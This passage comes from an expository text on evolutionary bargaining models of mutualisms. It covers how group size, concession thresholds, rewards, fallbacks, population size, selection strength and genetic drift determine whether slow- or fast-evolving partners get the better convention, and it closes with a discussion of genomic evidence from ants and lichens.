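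The tipping point also falls with group size if conceders don't share the cost, but it starts from a lower level. If each conceder bore the whole cost c, however many others conceded, the tipping point would be 1 − (c/b)^(1/(d − 1)). With b = 2 and c = 1, this is 0.5 for two players, 0.29 for three and 0.04 for twenty.

It matters more that a single concession secures the benefit for everybody. Suppose instead that a claimer gets 2 only if all its partners concede and otherwise gets nothing, while a conceder always gets 1. The tipping point rises with group size, from 0.5 for two players to 0.71 for three and 0.84 for five, and larger groups favor the slow side. Some real cases lie between these extremes, because a benefit may require a minimum number of conceders. Many deals involve only two parties at a time. A trader who bargains separately with each of twenty customers is playing twenty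 two-player games. The average payoffs are the same as in a single game, so the tipping point is too.

The models also treat group size, benefit and cost as fixed. Gokhale and Traulsen mention evidence that the amount a caterpillar secretes is correlated with the number of ants attending it, so the cost of conceding may vary with group size. Caterpillars of one species attracted ants most successfully in groups of four, which suggests that group size could evolve too. A population whose speed of adaptation puts it at a disadvantage might then compensate by changing the number of partners it deals with.

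The published evidence is mostly worked examples. Gokhale and Traulsen show results for particular group sizes at a single cost-to-benefit ratio, and Gao and colleagues vary the number of participants on one side while holding the other at eight. The result for a fast side that adjusts instantly holds for any group size because it follows directly from the payoffs. Nobody has given a general formula for the size of the basins of attraction when the difference in speed is finite and the sides have unequal numbers of partners, and Gao and colleagues estimate the sizes by simulation.

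## Unequal thresholds, payoffs and rewards

Two sides can differ in more than their number of partners. One side may need more concessions than the other before it gets any benefit, gain more when several players concede together, or lose less when a deal fails. Any of these differences can give the two sides different tipping points.

### Benefits that need several conceders

A caterpillar may be safe only if several ants stand guard, and some reef fish prefer cleaning stations with two cleaner fish to stations with one. Gokhale and Traulsen model such cases with a threshold M, the number of players in a group, counting oneself, who must concede before a player gets the benefit. If at least M players concede, payoffs are the same as in the previous section's group game, with b for a claimer and b − c/j for each of j conceders. If fewer concede, claimers get nothing and each conceder loses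 c/M.

In their example, two populations adapt at the same speed and play a three-player game. Population 1 always needs only one conceder, while population 2 needs one, two or three. The table shows what a member of population 2 gains by conceding instead of claiming when b = 2 and c = 1.

| Partners who concede | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
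| One | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.33 |
| Both | −0.33 | −0.33 | +1.67 |

With a threshold of one on both sides, the game is symmetric and each convention gets half of the starting mixes.

A threshold of two for population 2 removes one of the conventions. If population 1 claims and population 2 concedes, each member of population 2 is the only conceder in its group, so it loses 0.5 without any benefit and would do better to claim. The opposite convention survives because a member of population 2 that claims meets two conceders, which is enough to satisfy the threshold, and gets 2. The remaining convention therefore favours the population with the higher threshold.

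Not every starting mix leads there. Members of population 2 now do better by conceding when between about 15 and 90 per cent of population 1 concedes, and by claiming otherwise. From many starting mixes the populations cycle. Population 2 concedes more, so population 1 claims more. This leaves population 2 with too few conceding partners, so it claims more too, and population 1 goes back to conceding. Gokhale and Traulsen find that almost all starting mixes outside the region of these cycles lead to the remaining convention. Solving the equations for these payoffs shows that about 64 per cent of starting mixes lead to cycles and 36 per cent to the convention. The cycles are bad for population 2, whose members average 0.04 at the rest point the cycles surround, against 1.4 for population 1.

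By the same calculation, that basin shrinks to about 17 per cent of starting mixes if population 2 adapts eight times as fast as population 1, and grows to about 72 per cent if population 1 is the faster one. A slow population 2 is more likely to still be claiming when conceders pass 90 per cent of population 1, and from then on it has no reason to stop.

With a threshold of three, all three players must concede, so population 2 plays a coordination game, in which the best choice is to do what one's partners do rather than the opposite, as in the snowdrift game. Members of population 2 now do better by conceding if more than 41 per cent of population 1 concedes. Population 1 still does better by doing the opposite of population 2, as in the arms race described at the beginning. Neither convention is stable, and the populations cycle from almost every starting mix.

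If both populations needed three conceders, both would play a coordination game. They would end with everyone conceding, for a payoff of 1.67 each, or with everyone claiming, for a payoff of zero. Neither outcome favours one population, so no Red King or Red Queen effect is possible.

### Two versions of the replicator equation

These results come from the replicator equation used so far. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a modified version that divides the difference between a strategy's payoff and the population's average by that average:

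dx/dt = m · x · (πA − π̄₁) / π̄₁

The division doesn't move the tipping points, but it makes a population adapt more slowly when its average payoff is higher. A population that averages 3 responds half as fast to the same difference in payoff as one that averages 1.5. When the two populations have different payoffs, their relative speed therefore changes as they adapt, even if m and n are equal, and this changes the boundary between the outcomes.

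Gokhale and Traulsen ran the threshold example with both the standard and modified versions. With a threshold of one on both sides, they found no difference. With a threshold of two for population 2, populations that cycle in the standard version instead spiral into a mix of claimers and conceders in the modified one, and the basin of the remaining convention is much smaller. With a threshold of three, the populations in the modified version also spiral into a mix.

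The appropriate version depends on how strategies spread among individuals, and Gokhale and Traulsen leave that choice to whoever models a particular system. They also add a background payoff of 1 to every outcome so that no average payoff is negative. This does not affect the standard version, which depends only on payoff differences, but it does affect the modified version, which gets closer to the standard one as the background payoff increases.

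Gao and colleagues also use the modified version, apparently without a background payoff, which casts doubt on some of their results for thresholds. If a population's average payoff is negative, dividing by it reverses the direction of change. In one example, each group has five players but population 2 needs six conceders, so its members can never get the benefit. A conceder only loses c/6, so claiming is always better, yet they report that population 2 ends up conceding from every starting mix. They also report that everyone claiming is unstable when all five players must concede, although a lone conceder in that state would lose 0.2 and get nothing. Their results on rewards and partner numbers don't have this problem, because they use a threshold of one, so no payoff is negative.

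### Rewards for conceding together

In many partnerships the total benefit grows when more individuals contribute. Gao and colleagues model this by adding a reward to the group game. If k players in a group concede, and k is at least M, everyone in the group gets an extra w(1 − 1/k):

- a conceder gets b − c/k + w(1 − 1/k)
- a claimer gets b + w(1 − 1/k)

The parameter w measures the strength of the reward. A single conceder brings no reward, two bring everyone w/2, and a large number bring everyone nearly w. Claimers get the same reward as conceders because, in partnerships like the one between legumes and the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots, differences between individual partners may be too small to detect.

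Claimers share in the reward, but it still makes conceding more attractive because each additional conceder increases it. If j partners already concede, with j at least 1 and M = 1, one more concession raises the reward by w/(j(j + 1)), while the new conceder gives up c/(j + 1). Conceding is therefore worthwhile when j < w/c. Without the reward, it is worthwhile only if nobody else concedes. A larger w raises the tipping point, which favours the slow side.

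Gao and colleagues tested this in groups of twenty with b = 2, c = 1 and one species adapting at an eighth of the other's rate. Without a reward, the fast species had the larger basin, as it did in the twenty-player game of Gokhale and Traulsen. The slow species' basin expanded as the reward grew, and above a certain reward it was the larger of the two.

That value depends heavily on group size. The second column of this table gives the reward at which the tipping point reaches one half, calculated from the payoffs. The third gives the reward above which conceding is always better, so both populations concede and neither convention survives. The third column follows from a stability condition that Gao and colleagues derive, which requires w to exceed c times the number of partners.

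| Players in the group | Slow side gains the advantage above | Everyone concedes above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (it already has it) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 19 |

With three players, a reward of about a seventh of the basic benefit is enough to restore the slow side's advantage, but with twenty the reward must be much larger. At w = 5, the tipping point is still only 0.35. At w = 8.3, if ten players concede, each group member gets an extra 7.5, nearly four times the basic benefit of 2. The reversal is therefore plausible in small groups, but in large ones it requires most of the value to come from joint concession.

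An equal reward for both sides can only raise their common tipping point, so it can turn a Red Queen effect into a Red King effect but not the reverse. Gao and colleagues found that unequal rewards can cause either change. They fixed the slow species' reward at 1 in groups of five, and the advantage passed from one species to the other as they varied the fast species' reward.

The limit in which the fast side adjusts instantly shows why. In that limit, the fast side wins from 74 per cent of starting mixes if its reward is 0, 56 per cent if it is 1, and 32 per cent if it is 2. The slow side's reward does not affect these figures, as long as it is too small to make the slow side always concede. If both sides have a reward of 2, the slow side has the advantage, but cutting only the fast side's reward to 1 would give the fast side the advantage.

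A side with a smaller reward for joint concession gains because it has less reason to concede, and the other side then has to. Gao and colleagues found the same at equal speeds of adaptation, where the species with the smaller reward got the larger share.

### Why winning more often can mean gaining less

With equal payoffs, the side with the larger basin also has the higher average payoff. This no longer follows when the benefits or costs differ. Gao and colleagues therefore calculate each species' expected benefit. Let S₁ be the share of starting mixes that lead to the convention in which species 1 concedes, and S₂ the share that lead to the one in which species 2 concedes. Then

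B₁ = S₁(b₁ − c₁) + S₂b₁

B₂ = S₁b₂ + S₂(b₂ − c₂)

Because S₁ and S₂ add up to 1, this simplifies to B₁ = b₁ − S₁c₁ and B₂ = b₂ − S₂c₂. Each species gets its full benefit minus the cost of conceding multiplied by how often it ends up conceding.

Suppose that both sides of a two-player game have a benefit of 2, but conceding costs the fast side 1.6 and the slow side only 0.4. The fast side's tipping point is one third, so if it adjusts immediately, it wins from two thirds of the starting mixes. It gets 2 when it wins and 0.4 when it loses, an average of 1.47. The slow side gets 2 when it wins and 1.6 when it loses, an average of 1.73. The fast side gets its preferred convention twice as often as the slow side, which is a Red Queen effect if one counts conventions, but the slow side has the higher average payoff.

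Differences in benefit can have the same result. If b₁ = 3, b₂ = 2 and both costs are 1, species 1 gets at least 2 in every convention and species 2 gets at most 2, so species 1 would do no worse than species 2 even if it always lost.

The formula includes b and c but not the reward, although in groups of five a claimer who faces four conceders gets an extra three quarters of w. Unequal rewards can therefore change which species comes out ahead. The formula also compares the two sides' payoffs directly, which makes sense if both are sums of money but is harder to justify for an ant colony and a caterpillar, whose payoffs are chances of survival and reproduction.

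The scale of the payoffs can also affect how fast a population adapts. In the standard replicator equation, doubling both b and c for one population leaves its tipping point unchanged but doubles every difference in payoff, so the population adapts twice as fast. In the modified version, the doubling cancels out, provided that there is no background payoff. A population with more at stake can therefore adapt faster than its partner in the standard version but no faster in the modified one. In the standard equation, unequal selection strength (how strongly a difference in payoff affects copying) has the same effect as unequal payoff scales.

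### A fallback for the fast side

In the Nash demand game considered earlier, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. Real bargainers usually have something to fall back on, such as another buyer or doing the work themselves. The calculation below is arithmetic on the payoffs of that game and does not come from a published model.

As before, each side demands either L or H = 10 − L. If both demand H, the fast side now gets a fallback f, which is smaller than L. Let c be the share of the slow side that concedes. A member of the fast side gets L for certain by conceding. By claiming, it gets H from conceders and f from claimers, an average of cH + (1 − c)f. The two are equal when

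c = (L − f)/(H − f),

so this is the fast side's tipping point. The fallback reduces the risk of claiming from L to L − f and leaves the gain, H − L, as it was.

With a low demand L of 4 and a high demand H of 6, the tipping point is 2/3 without a fallback, 1/2 with a fallback f of 2, and 1/3 with a fallback of 3. If the fast side adjusts at once, the share of starting mixes from which it wins rises from 33 to 50 to 67 per cent. A fallback of 3 out of 10 thus turns a Red King effect into a Red Queen effect. In general, the tipping point falls below one half when f exceeds 2L − H.

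The slow side's fallback, g, does not appear in the formula. A fast side that adjusts at once has settled on claiming or conceding before the slow side moves. Against claimers, the slow side gets L by conceding and g by claiming, so it concedes as long as g is less than L. Against conceders, it claims whatever its fallback is. The direction in which the slow side moves therefore depends only on the order of its payoffs, which g does not change until it exceeds L. Beyond that point the slow side never concedes, and the fast side always loses.

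When the difference in speed is finite, both fallbacks matter. The table shows the share of starting mixes from which the fast side wins with demands of 4 and 6, based on the replicator equations. In the column for equal speeds, "fast side" means the side with the first fallback.

| Fast side's fallback | Slow side's fallback | Equal speeds | 8 times as fast | Adjusts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
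| 0 | 0 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| 0 | 3 | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 67% |

If only the fast side has a fallback, it wins because of the fallback. At equal speeds it would win from 73 per cent of starting mixes, and adapting faster slightly lowers that figure. If both sides have a fallback of 3, neither has an advantage at equal speeds, so the fast side's lead comes entirely from its speed. The fast side can therefore win equally often in two bargains for different reasons, and slowing it down would help the slow side only in the bargain where speed is the reason.

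A side's gain from a deal is its payoff minus its fallback. With f = 3 and instant adjustment, the fast side averages 5.3 and the slow side 4.7. The fast side would have had 3 without a deal, so it gains only 2.3, while a slow side with no fallback gains 4.7.

Evolutionary models of bargaining between social groups also find that a better fallback, which economists usually call the disagreement point, helps. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, modelled academics who divide the work and credit of joint projects, and found that the less powerful partner can end up at a disadvantage when the other has less to lose if the collaboration fails. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, recount a related 1993 proof by the economist Peyton Young. In Young's model, two populations settle in the long run on the division that maximises the product of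 their gains over their fallbacks. With fallbacks of 3 and 0 and a total of 10, that division is 6.5 to 3.5. These models are about power rather than speed, but the effect is in the same direction as in the arithmetic above.

LaCroix and O'Connor then ask what happens when only some members of a group have a better fallback. They simulate two groups of equal size, whose agents can demand a low share, exactly half or a high share. Each agent remembers the demands of its last few opponents from each group and makes the demand that would have done best against them. Even one member with a better fallback makes it more likely that the whole group ends up making the high demand. But the convention can still go against the group, and then a member with a good fallback gets the smaller share.

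The two-demand game with instant adjustment produces both outcomes. Suppose that half of the slow side concedes and that nobody on the slow side has a fallback. On the fast side, some members have a fallback of 3 and the rest have none. Those with a fallback claim, because claiming is better for them when more than a third of the slow side concedes. The others concede, because their threshold is two thirds. If more than a third of the fast side claims, the slow side does better by conceding, and its share of conceders rises past two thirds. The rest of the fast side then starts to claim too, and they get 6 without having a fallback. If less than a third of the fast side claims, the slow side claims more and more until even those with a fallback do better by conceding, and everyone on the fast side gets 4.

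A few powerful members have less effect here than in the simulations, where one is enough to shift the odds. Random matching and short memories give a single member some influence in the simulations, but one member has none in an infinite population that mixes at random.

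## Small populations and random drift

The calculations so far treat populations as infinitely large, so a strategy with a lower payoff than its alternative always declines. In a population of fifty, such a strategy can spread by chance, which biologists call drift. Drift matters little while two populations are first settling into a convention, but later it can move them from that convention to the other. Veller and colleagues modeled drift and found that it often reverses the advantage, so the side that does better at first, whether fast or slow, can do worse in the long run.

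### How the finite model works

The model uses the same game, with payoffs 2, 1 and k. Population 1 has N₁ members and population 2 has N₂. Time passes in small steps, and in each step the following happens:

1. Every individual receives its average payoff against the members of the other population.
2. This payoff π sets the individual's fitness, 1 + wπ.
3. Chance selects one of the two populations.
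4. Within that population, chance selects one individual to reproduce and one to die. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, but everyone is equally likely to die.
5. The offspring replaces the individual that died. It usually has its parent's strategy, but occasionally it has the other one, which is a mutation.

A population can be faster than its partner because of its generation time, mutation rate, selection strength or size. If it has a shorter generation time, it is picked at random more often in the third step, so its members are born and die more often. If it has a higher mutation rate, its offspring try the other strategy more often.

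The selection strength w determines how much payoffs affect fitness. Suppose claimers get a payoff of 2 and conceders get 1.5. With w = 0.05, their fitnesses are 1.10 and 1.075, so a claimer is only 2.3 per cent more likely than a conceder to reproduce. With w = 0.5, their fitnesses are 2 and 1.75, and a claimer is 14 per cent more likely to reproduce.

Population size affects how much luck matters, but not how often an individual is born or dies. Veller and colleagues prove that a larger population adopts higher-payoff strategies at a higher rate and lower-payoff ones at a lower rate.

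This way of updating a population, called the Moran process, also models learning by imitation. The individual that "dies" represents someone who drops a strategy, and the "parent" is the person they copy. A short generation time then means people reconsider often, a high mutation rate means they often experiment, and strong selection means they pay close attention to who is doing well.

Luck enters through the choice of who reproduces and who dies. Suppose that all of population 1 claims, all of population 2 concedes, and one member of population 2 mutates to claiming. It gets 0 while the rest of its population gets 1. Let r be the mutant's fitness divided by that of the others. The chance that its descendants eventually take over the population is

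(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

With N = 50 and w = 0.05, r is 1/1.05 and the mutation has a 0.48 per cent chance of taking over. A mutation with no effect on payoff would have a chance of 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. Selection therefore cuts the chance to about a quarter of that, whereas the replicator equations would put it at zero.

### What each source of speed does

Veller and colleagues vary one source of speed at a time and keep the other three equal. Each cell of the table shows whether more of the feature on the left helps or hurts a population in the bargaining game.

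| Source of speed | Small k, short run | Small k, long run | Large k, short run | Large k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Helps | No effect | Hurts | No effect |
| More frequent mutation | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |
| Larger population | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |

The short-run columns match the earlier result for infinite populations. In the long run, the effects of selection strength and population size reverse, and the effect of generation time disappears.

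The short-run entries come from the computations in the section on the tipping point, which cover only k = 0.5 and k = 1.5. The long-run entries are mathematical results for very rare mutations. When populations differ in selection strength or size, Veller and colleagues prove these results only for slight differences between large enough populations, and rely on numerical calculations for bigger differences. The long-run boundary between small and large k is 1/(1 + w), not exactly 1, so it is 0.95 for w = 0.05 and 0.87 for w = 0.15.

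### Why the long run reverses the short run

The long-run outcome depends on how often the populations leave each convention, not on which one they reach first. Switching from one convention to the other takes two steps, because both populations have to change and mutations are too rare for them to change together. Selection opposes the first step, since nobody gains by departing from a convention alone, but favors the second. Between the steps, the populations are in one of two mismatched states, in which either both sides concede or both claim.

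To reach the state in which both concede, the winning side has to drift into conceding, and its members' payoff falls from 2 to k. To reach the state in which both claim, the losing side has to drift into claiming, and its members' payoff falls from 1 to 0. For N = 50 and w = 0.05, the formula above gives these chances that a single mutant takes over:

| Step out of the convention | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
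|---|---|---|
| Winning side drifts into conceding | 0.22% | 1.08% |
| Losing side drifts into claiming | 0.48% | 0.48% |

So at k = 1.5 a convention usually breaks down because the winners start to concede, and at k = 0.5 because the losers start to claim.

A population under weaker selection drifts more easily. At k = 1.5, this is a disadvantage because the population is more likely to give up the convention it prefers, after which its partner can start claiming and take the larger share. At k = 0.5, it is an advantage because the population is more likely to abandon the convention it dislikes. Both sides then get nothing until one concedes, and if the former winners concede first, the former losers have the better convention. A smaller population also drifts more easily, so it has the same advantage and disadvantage.

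One computation in the paper's appendix shows this for two populations of 50, with selection ten times as strong in one (w = 0.5) as in the other (w = 0.05). When mutations are rarest, the convention preferred by the weakly selected population prevails about 32 per cent of the time at k = 1.5, and the one preferred by the strongly selected population about 64 per cent. At k = 0.5 the figures are 68 and 31 per cent.

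These figures nearly follow from the takeover chances in the table. The strongly selected population almost never drifts against its payoffs, so the weakly selected one breaks nearly all the conventions. At k = 0.5, a claiming mutant in a losing population is 2.2 times as likely to take over as a conceding mutant in a winning one, and the weakly selected population spends about 2.2 times as long in its better convention as in its worse one. At k = 1.5, the conceding mutant is 2.3 times as likely to take over, and the weakly selected population is in its worse convention about twice as often as its better one.

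Tenfold differences in population size have a similar effect. When the populations have 25 and 250 members and w = 0.2 in both, the small population has its preferred convention 13 per cent of the time at k = 1.5 and 76 per cent at k = 0.5.

### The time spent in each state

If mutations are rare enough, each one takes over or dies out before the next arises. The populations are then nearly always in one of four pure states, the two conventions and the two mismatches. The stationary distribution is the share of time they spend in each state in the long run, and it does not depend on where they started. It also gives the expected proportion of many independent pairs of populations in each state at a given moment, once they have evolved for long enough.

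When both populations have the same size N and selection strength w, the times are in the proportions

(A,C) : (A,D) : (B,C) : (B,D) = 1 : (1/(1 + w))^(N − 1) : ((1 + kw)/(1 + 2w))^(N − 1) : 1.

Dividing each term by the sum of all four gives the share of time. For N = 50 and w = 0.05, the term for (A,D) is 1.05^(−49), or 0.092. The term for (B,C) is (1.025/1.10)^49 = 0.031 at k = 0.5 and (1.075/1.10)^49 = 0.324 at k = 1.5. The shares are then as follows:

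| State | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 claims, population 2 concedes (A,C) | 47.1% | 41.4% |
| Population 1 concedes, population 2 claims (B,D) | 47.1% | 41.4% |
| Both claim (A,D) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Both concede (B,C) | 1.5% | 13.4% |

At k = 0.5, the populations spend almost three times as long with both sides claiming as with both conceding, although everyone's payoff is 0 when both claim and 0.5 when both concede. When one side claims and the other concedes, a conceder who switches to claiming loses only 1, while a claimer who switches to conceding loses 1.5, so the populations drift more easily into both claiming. They also leave that state more slowly, because whoever switches gains less. Both states become rare in larger populations. With N = 100, both sides concede only about 5 per cent of the time at k = 1.5.

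### Why generation time and mutation rate cancel out

The formula for the stationary distribution does not include generation times or mutation rates. Two populations with the same size and selection strength are therefore equally successful in the long run, even if one has generations ten times as long.

Moving from (A,C) to (A,D) requires a change in population 2, and so does moving back. If population 2 mutates ten times as often, it makes both moves ten times as often, and the ratio of the times spent in the two states stays the same. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring states. A population with short generations or frequent mutations usually makes both the move into a new convention and the move out of it.

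In the short run, the populations move into conventions but not out of them, so nothing offsets the effect of generation time. The effect of stronger selection does not cancel even in the long run, because stronger selection makes steps that increase a payoff more frequent and steps that reduce it less frequent.

The cancellation is exact only if mutations are very rare. Veller and colleagues also computed long-run outcomes with one mutation per hundred births, in populations of 50 with w = 0.2. When one population had a tenth of its partner's mutation rate, its preferred convention held 55 per cent of the time at k = 0.5, and its partner's held 45 per cent of the time. At k = 1.5, the figures were 41 and 52 per cent.

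One explanation is that frequent mutation keeps pushing a population towards an even mix of claimers and conceders. When half of the partners concede, claiming gives the higher payoff if k is below 1, and conceding does if k is above 1. The population with fewer mutations can follow these incentives more closely, so it tends to claim when k is below 1 and concede when k is above 1.

For very weak selection there is an exact formula. Population 1's long-run advantage, meaning the frequency of (A,C) encounters minus that of (B,D) encounters, is

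A(1 − k)(u₁ − u₂) × (−1),

where u₁ and u₂ are the probabilities of mutation per birth and A is a positive number that depends on w, N and the mutation rates. The less mutable population therefore does better when k is below 1 and worse when k is above 1. The advantage is tiny where the formula is accurate. With N = 50, w = 0.002, k = 0.5 and mutation probabilities of 0.1 and 1 per cent, it is less than 0.2 percentage points.

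The short-run advantage of a population with shorter generations can persist in the long run if mutations are moderately common. At k = 0.5 and one mutation per thousand births, a population with generations ten times as long as its partner's had its preferred convention 39 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for its partner. Frequent mutation can also reverse the effect of selection strength. In the example with w = 0.05 against w = 0.5 and k = 1.5, the weakly selected population did worse when mutations were rare, but at one mutation per hundred births it had the better convention 46 per cent of the time and the worse one 35 per cent.

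### How large the effect is

A small difference in selection strength can have a large effect. Veller and colleagues consider two populations of 100 members, both with selection strength w = 0.15, and raise population 1's to 0.16. At k = 1.5, this increases the ratio of time spent in population 1's preferred convention to time spent in the other by 35 per cent. Leaving mismatches aside, the split changes from equal to about 57 per cent in population 1's preferred convention and 43 per cent in the other. At k = 0.8, the same change lowers the ratio by 30 per cent, so population 1 has its preferred convention only about 41 per cent of the time.

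The effect is large because tiny differences in fitness compound. If all switches pass through the state in which both sides concede, the ratio of the times in the two conventions works out as

((1 + 2w₁)/(1 + kw₁))^(N₁ − 1) / ((1 + 2w₂)/(1 + kw₂))^(N₂ − 1).

Against conceders at k = 1.5, the fitness advantage of claiming over conceding is 1.0645 in population 1 and 1.0612 in population 2. These differ by only 0.3 per cent, but their ratio raised to the 99th power is about 1.36, close to the reported increase.

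At k = 0.8, some switches go through the state in which both sides claim, and others go through the state in which both concede. If all of them took the first route, the ratio would fall by 58 per cent. The second route favours the more strongly selected side, which reduces the fall to about 30 per cent.

Increasing the size of one population from 100 to 105 has effects of similar magnitude. Varying the relative mutation rates and generation times across ten orders of magnitude changes the ratio less than either of these small adjustments.

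When selection strengths differ by more, the direction of the effect can depend on the size of the difference. If k = 0.9, the two routes out of a convention are equally easy at w = 0.11. Suppose population 2 has w = 0.15. According to numerical calculations in the appendix, population 1 then does better if its own selection strength is above 0.15 or below 0.11, and worse if it is in between. The rule that weak selection hurts when k is "large" therefore holds only for modest differences in this range.

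### How long the long run takes

The long run begins once the starting point no longer matters, and the time this takes is called the mixing time. For the populations of about 50 in these examples, Veller and colleagues put it at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations, compared with 50 for their short-run results.

The mixing time rises steeply with population size, because the populations have to drift against selection to leave a convention. The table shows the average wait to leave by the easier of the two routes, for w = 0.05 in both populations and one mutation per thousand births. The waits follow from the takeover formula and treat each mutant separately, which is a rough approximation for the largest populations.

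| Members in each population | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,200 generations | 1,900 generations |
| 100 | 26,000 | 3,900 |
| 200 | 1.7 million | 21,000 |
| 500 | 1.6 trillion | 8.4 million |

Only about half of these departures end in the other convention, since either population may take the next step, so a switch takes about twice as long as a departure. The waits are shorter at k = 1.5 because a winner who drifts into conceding loses only 0.5. Stronger selection makes departures rarer, and multiplying w by ten at a population of 50 has about the same effect as making the population several times larger.

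Veller and colleagues conclude that the stationary distribution has no practical relevance for large populations under strong selection. Such populations reach a convention and stay there, so the short-run results apply. Populations can reach the long run within a realistic time if they are small, if selection is weak, or if they are large but consist of many small groups with little contact between them. Many symbiotic species have this structure.

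Arms races reach their long run sooner because one population can always gain by changing its strategy, so neither has to take a step against selection. For populations of 50, the long run begins after about 100 to 1,000 generations, and with strong selection it begins sooner in larger populations. The faster population wins in the long run whatever makes it fast, including generation time and mutation rate. When w = 0.2, a population whose generations are ten times as long as the other's is in the states it prefers only about 10 per cent of the time. Generation time does not cancel out here because the populations move around a cycle instead of back and forth between the same states, and the slower one spends longer in the states where it is losing.

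### When demands can take any size

Two strategies per side are a reasonable simplification when partners divide tasks, but many bargains concern an amount. Veller and colleagues therefore also simulated a game in which each side chooses a number between 0 and 1, which they call its activity level. Population 1 chooses x and population 2 chooses y. If x + y is more than 1, both get nothing. Otherwise the payoffs are

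population 1: αx + (1 − α)y

population 2: αy + (1 − α)x,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player benefits from its own activity. With α = 0.75, x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, population 1 gets 0.45 and population 2 gets 0.55. As α approaches 1, each side simply gets the share it chose, and the game becomes the Nash demand game with nothing to fall back on. If α is below one half, the side with the lower activity does better, as when the activity is a contribution to a common task.

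Any pair of numbers that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, so there is a continuous line of possible conventions rather than just two. The simulations start with both sides at 0. Each mutation changes a population's number by at most 0.05 and either takes over or disappears before the next one arises.

In the short run, both populations raise their numbers until they reach the line, so the faster one has the higher number at that point, whichever of the four sources makes it faster. With α = 0.75, the higher number gives it the larger payoff.

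The starting point contributes to this result, because simulations that begin at 0 never pass through a phase in which both sides ask for too much and have to back down. In the two-demand game, the slow side gains during that phase.

In the long run, the populations drift along the line, in a direction that depends on selection strength and population size. Suppose they are at x = 0.4 and y = 0.6 with α = 0.75 and w = 0.5. A mutant in population 1 that asks for 0.41 gets nothing, so it has practically no chance of taking over. A mutant that asks for 0.39 loses only 0.0075. In a population of 100, its chance of taking over is 0.86 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutation. Drift therefore almost always lowers a population's demand slightly.

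Small or weakly selected populations more often make mistakes such as lowering their demand. When one does, some of the total is left over, and the population under stronger selection is more likely to claim it. Over many repetitions, this shifts the division towards the more strongly selected population. At α = 0.75, the faster population gains in both the short and the long run if its speed comes from stronger selection or greater size. Differences in generation time and mutation rate have little effect in the long run. At α = 0.25, the populations' strategy values move in the same way, but the lower value now has the higher payoff, so the slower population gains.

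The published simulations cover only these two values of α. The reasoning also applies at α = 1, where asking for slightly less lowers the payoff a little, while asking for slightly more loses all of it. Speed is therefore probably an advantage in the Nash demand game with a continuous range of demands, at least from low starting demands. When the only possible demands are 4 and 6, by contrast, the slow side has the advantage in the short run.

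### What genomes can and cannot show

Biologists have looked for traces of these effects by comparing how fast the genomes of different species change. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, sequenced seven species of the ant genus *Pseudomyrmex*. Three of them independently evolved to live only in particular plants, which house them in hollow thorns, trunks or leaf stalks, and to attack animals that try to eat the plant. The other four are generalists, which nest in various places and flee when threatened.

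In each of three comparisons, the genome of a plant-living ant had changed faster than that of its closest generalist relative. The difference appeared both in genes and in the stretches between them. However, the genome of one plant-living ant had changed more slowly than that of a more distantly related generalist.

In this case, the species in a mutually beneficial partnership evolved faster, but the lichen study, *Should we hail the Red King?*, found the opposite. It compared about 2,000 genes in lichen-forming fungi and in related fungi that do not form lichens, and the genomes of the lichen-forming species had changed more slowly. For several reasons, neither result tests the Red King effect, so the faster evolution in the first case is not evidence against it.

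The Red King effect concerns how fast two partners evolve relative to each other, but the ant study compares ants with other ants and the lichen study compares fungi with other fungi. An ant that evolves faster than its free-living relatives could evolve either faster or slower than the plant it lives in. Neither study measured how the partners divide the benefits, so even a comparison of the partners' rates would not show whether the slower one gets more.

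The models predict which species gets the better convention at given rates of evolution, not that species in partnerships will evolve slowly. Veller and colleagues raise this point with the ant study in mind. Long generations might help a population in its bargain with another species, while individuals with shorter generations still leave more descendants within the population. Slowness would then be a public good, which benefits everyone but which no individual gains by providing. Natural selection might favour it if the partners lived in many isolated places and the more successful local populations sent out more migrants, but that would require a different model.

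Rates of change in DNA also measure the wrong kinds of speed for the bargaining model. Much of the change in a genome is neutral, with no effect on survival or reproduction. A population of N individuals produces new neutral mutations in proportion to N, but each has only a 1/N chance of taking over, so population size cancels out. The rate of neutral change depends on the mutation rate and the generation time. In the bargaining model, these two sources of speed have little or no effect in the long run when mutations are rare. Selection strength and population size, which matter most in the model, do not affect the neutral rate.

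Biologists' explanations for the observed rates reflect this problem. For the lichens, they suggest that the cause is the fungi's longer generations, not a difference in selection. That explanation does not fit the ants. Generation time alone would make the plant-living ants' genomes change more slowly, because their colonies grow for several years before they produce offspring that can found new colonies, while generalists start several times sooner. Rubin and Moreau also found no consistent difference in population size.

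They suggest that the most likely cause is a combination of weaker selection against harmful mutations and stronger selection for new traits. A species tied to a partner has to adapt to changes in that partner as well as to its own surroundings. For example, acacias make sucrose-free nectar, which most *Pseudomyrmex* ants find unattractive, and the ants that live in acacias have lost the ability to digest sucrose. Other possible causes are a burst of change when the ants first moved into plants, a diet that damages DNA, and the extra cell divisions needed to produce the many offspring of large, long-lived colonies. The data do not show which explanation is right.

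A direct test would have to compare the two partners in many separate partnerships, with estimates of each partner's population size, how much the partnership matters to its survival and reproduction, and how the benefits are divided. It would also need a reason to think that the payoffs correspond to a small or a large k, since the model predicts opposite results for the two.

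## Majorities and minorities in models and experiments with people

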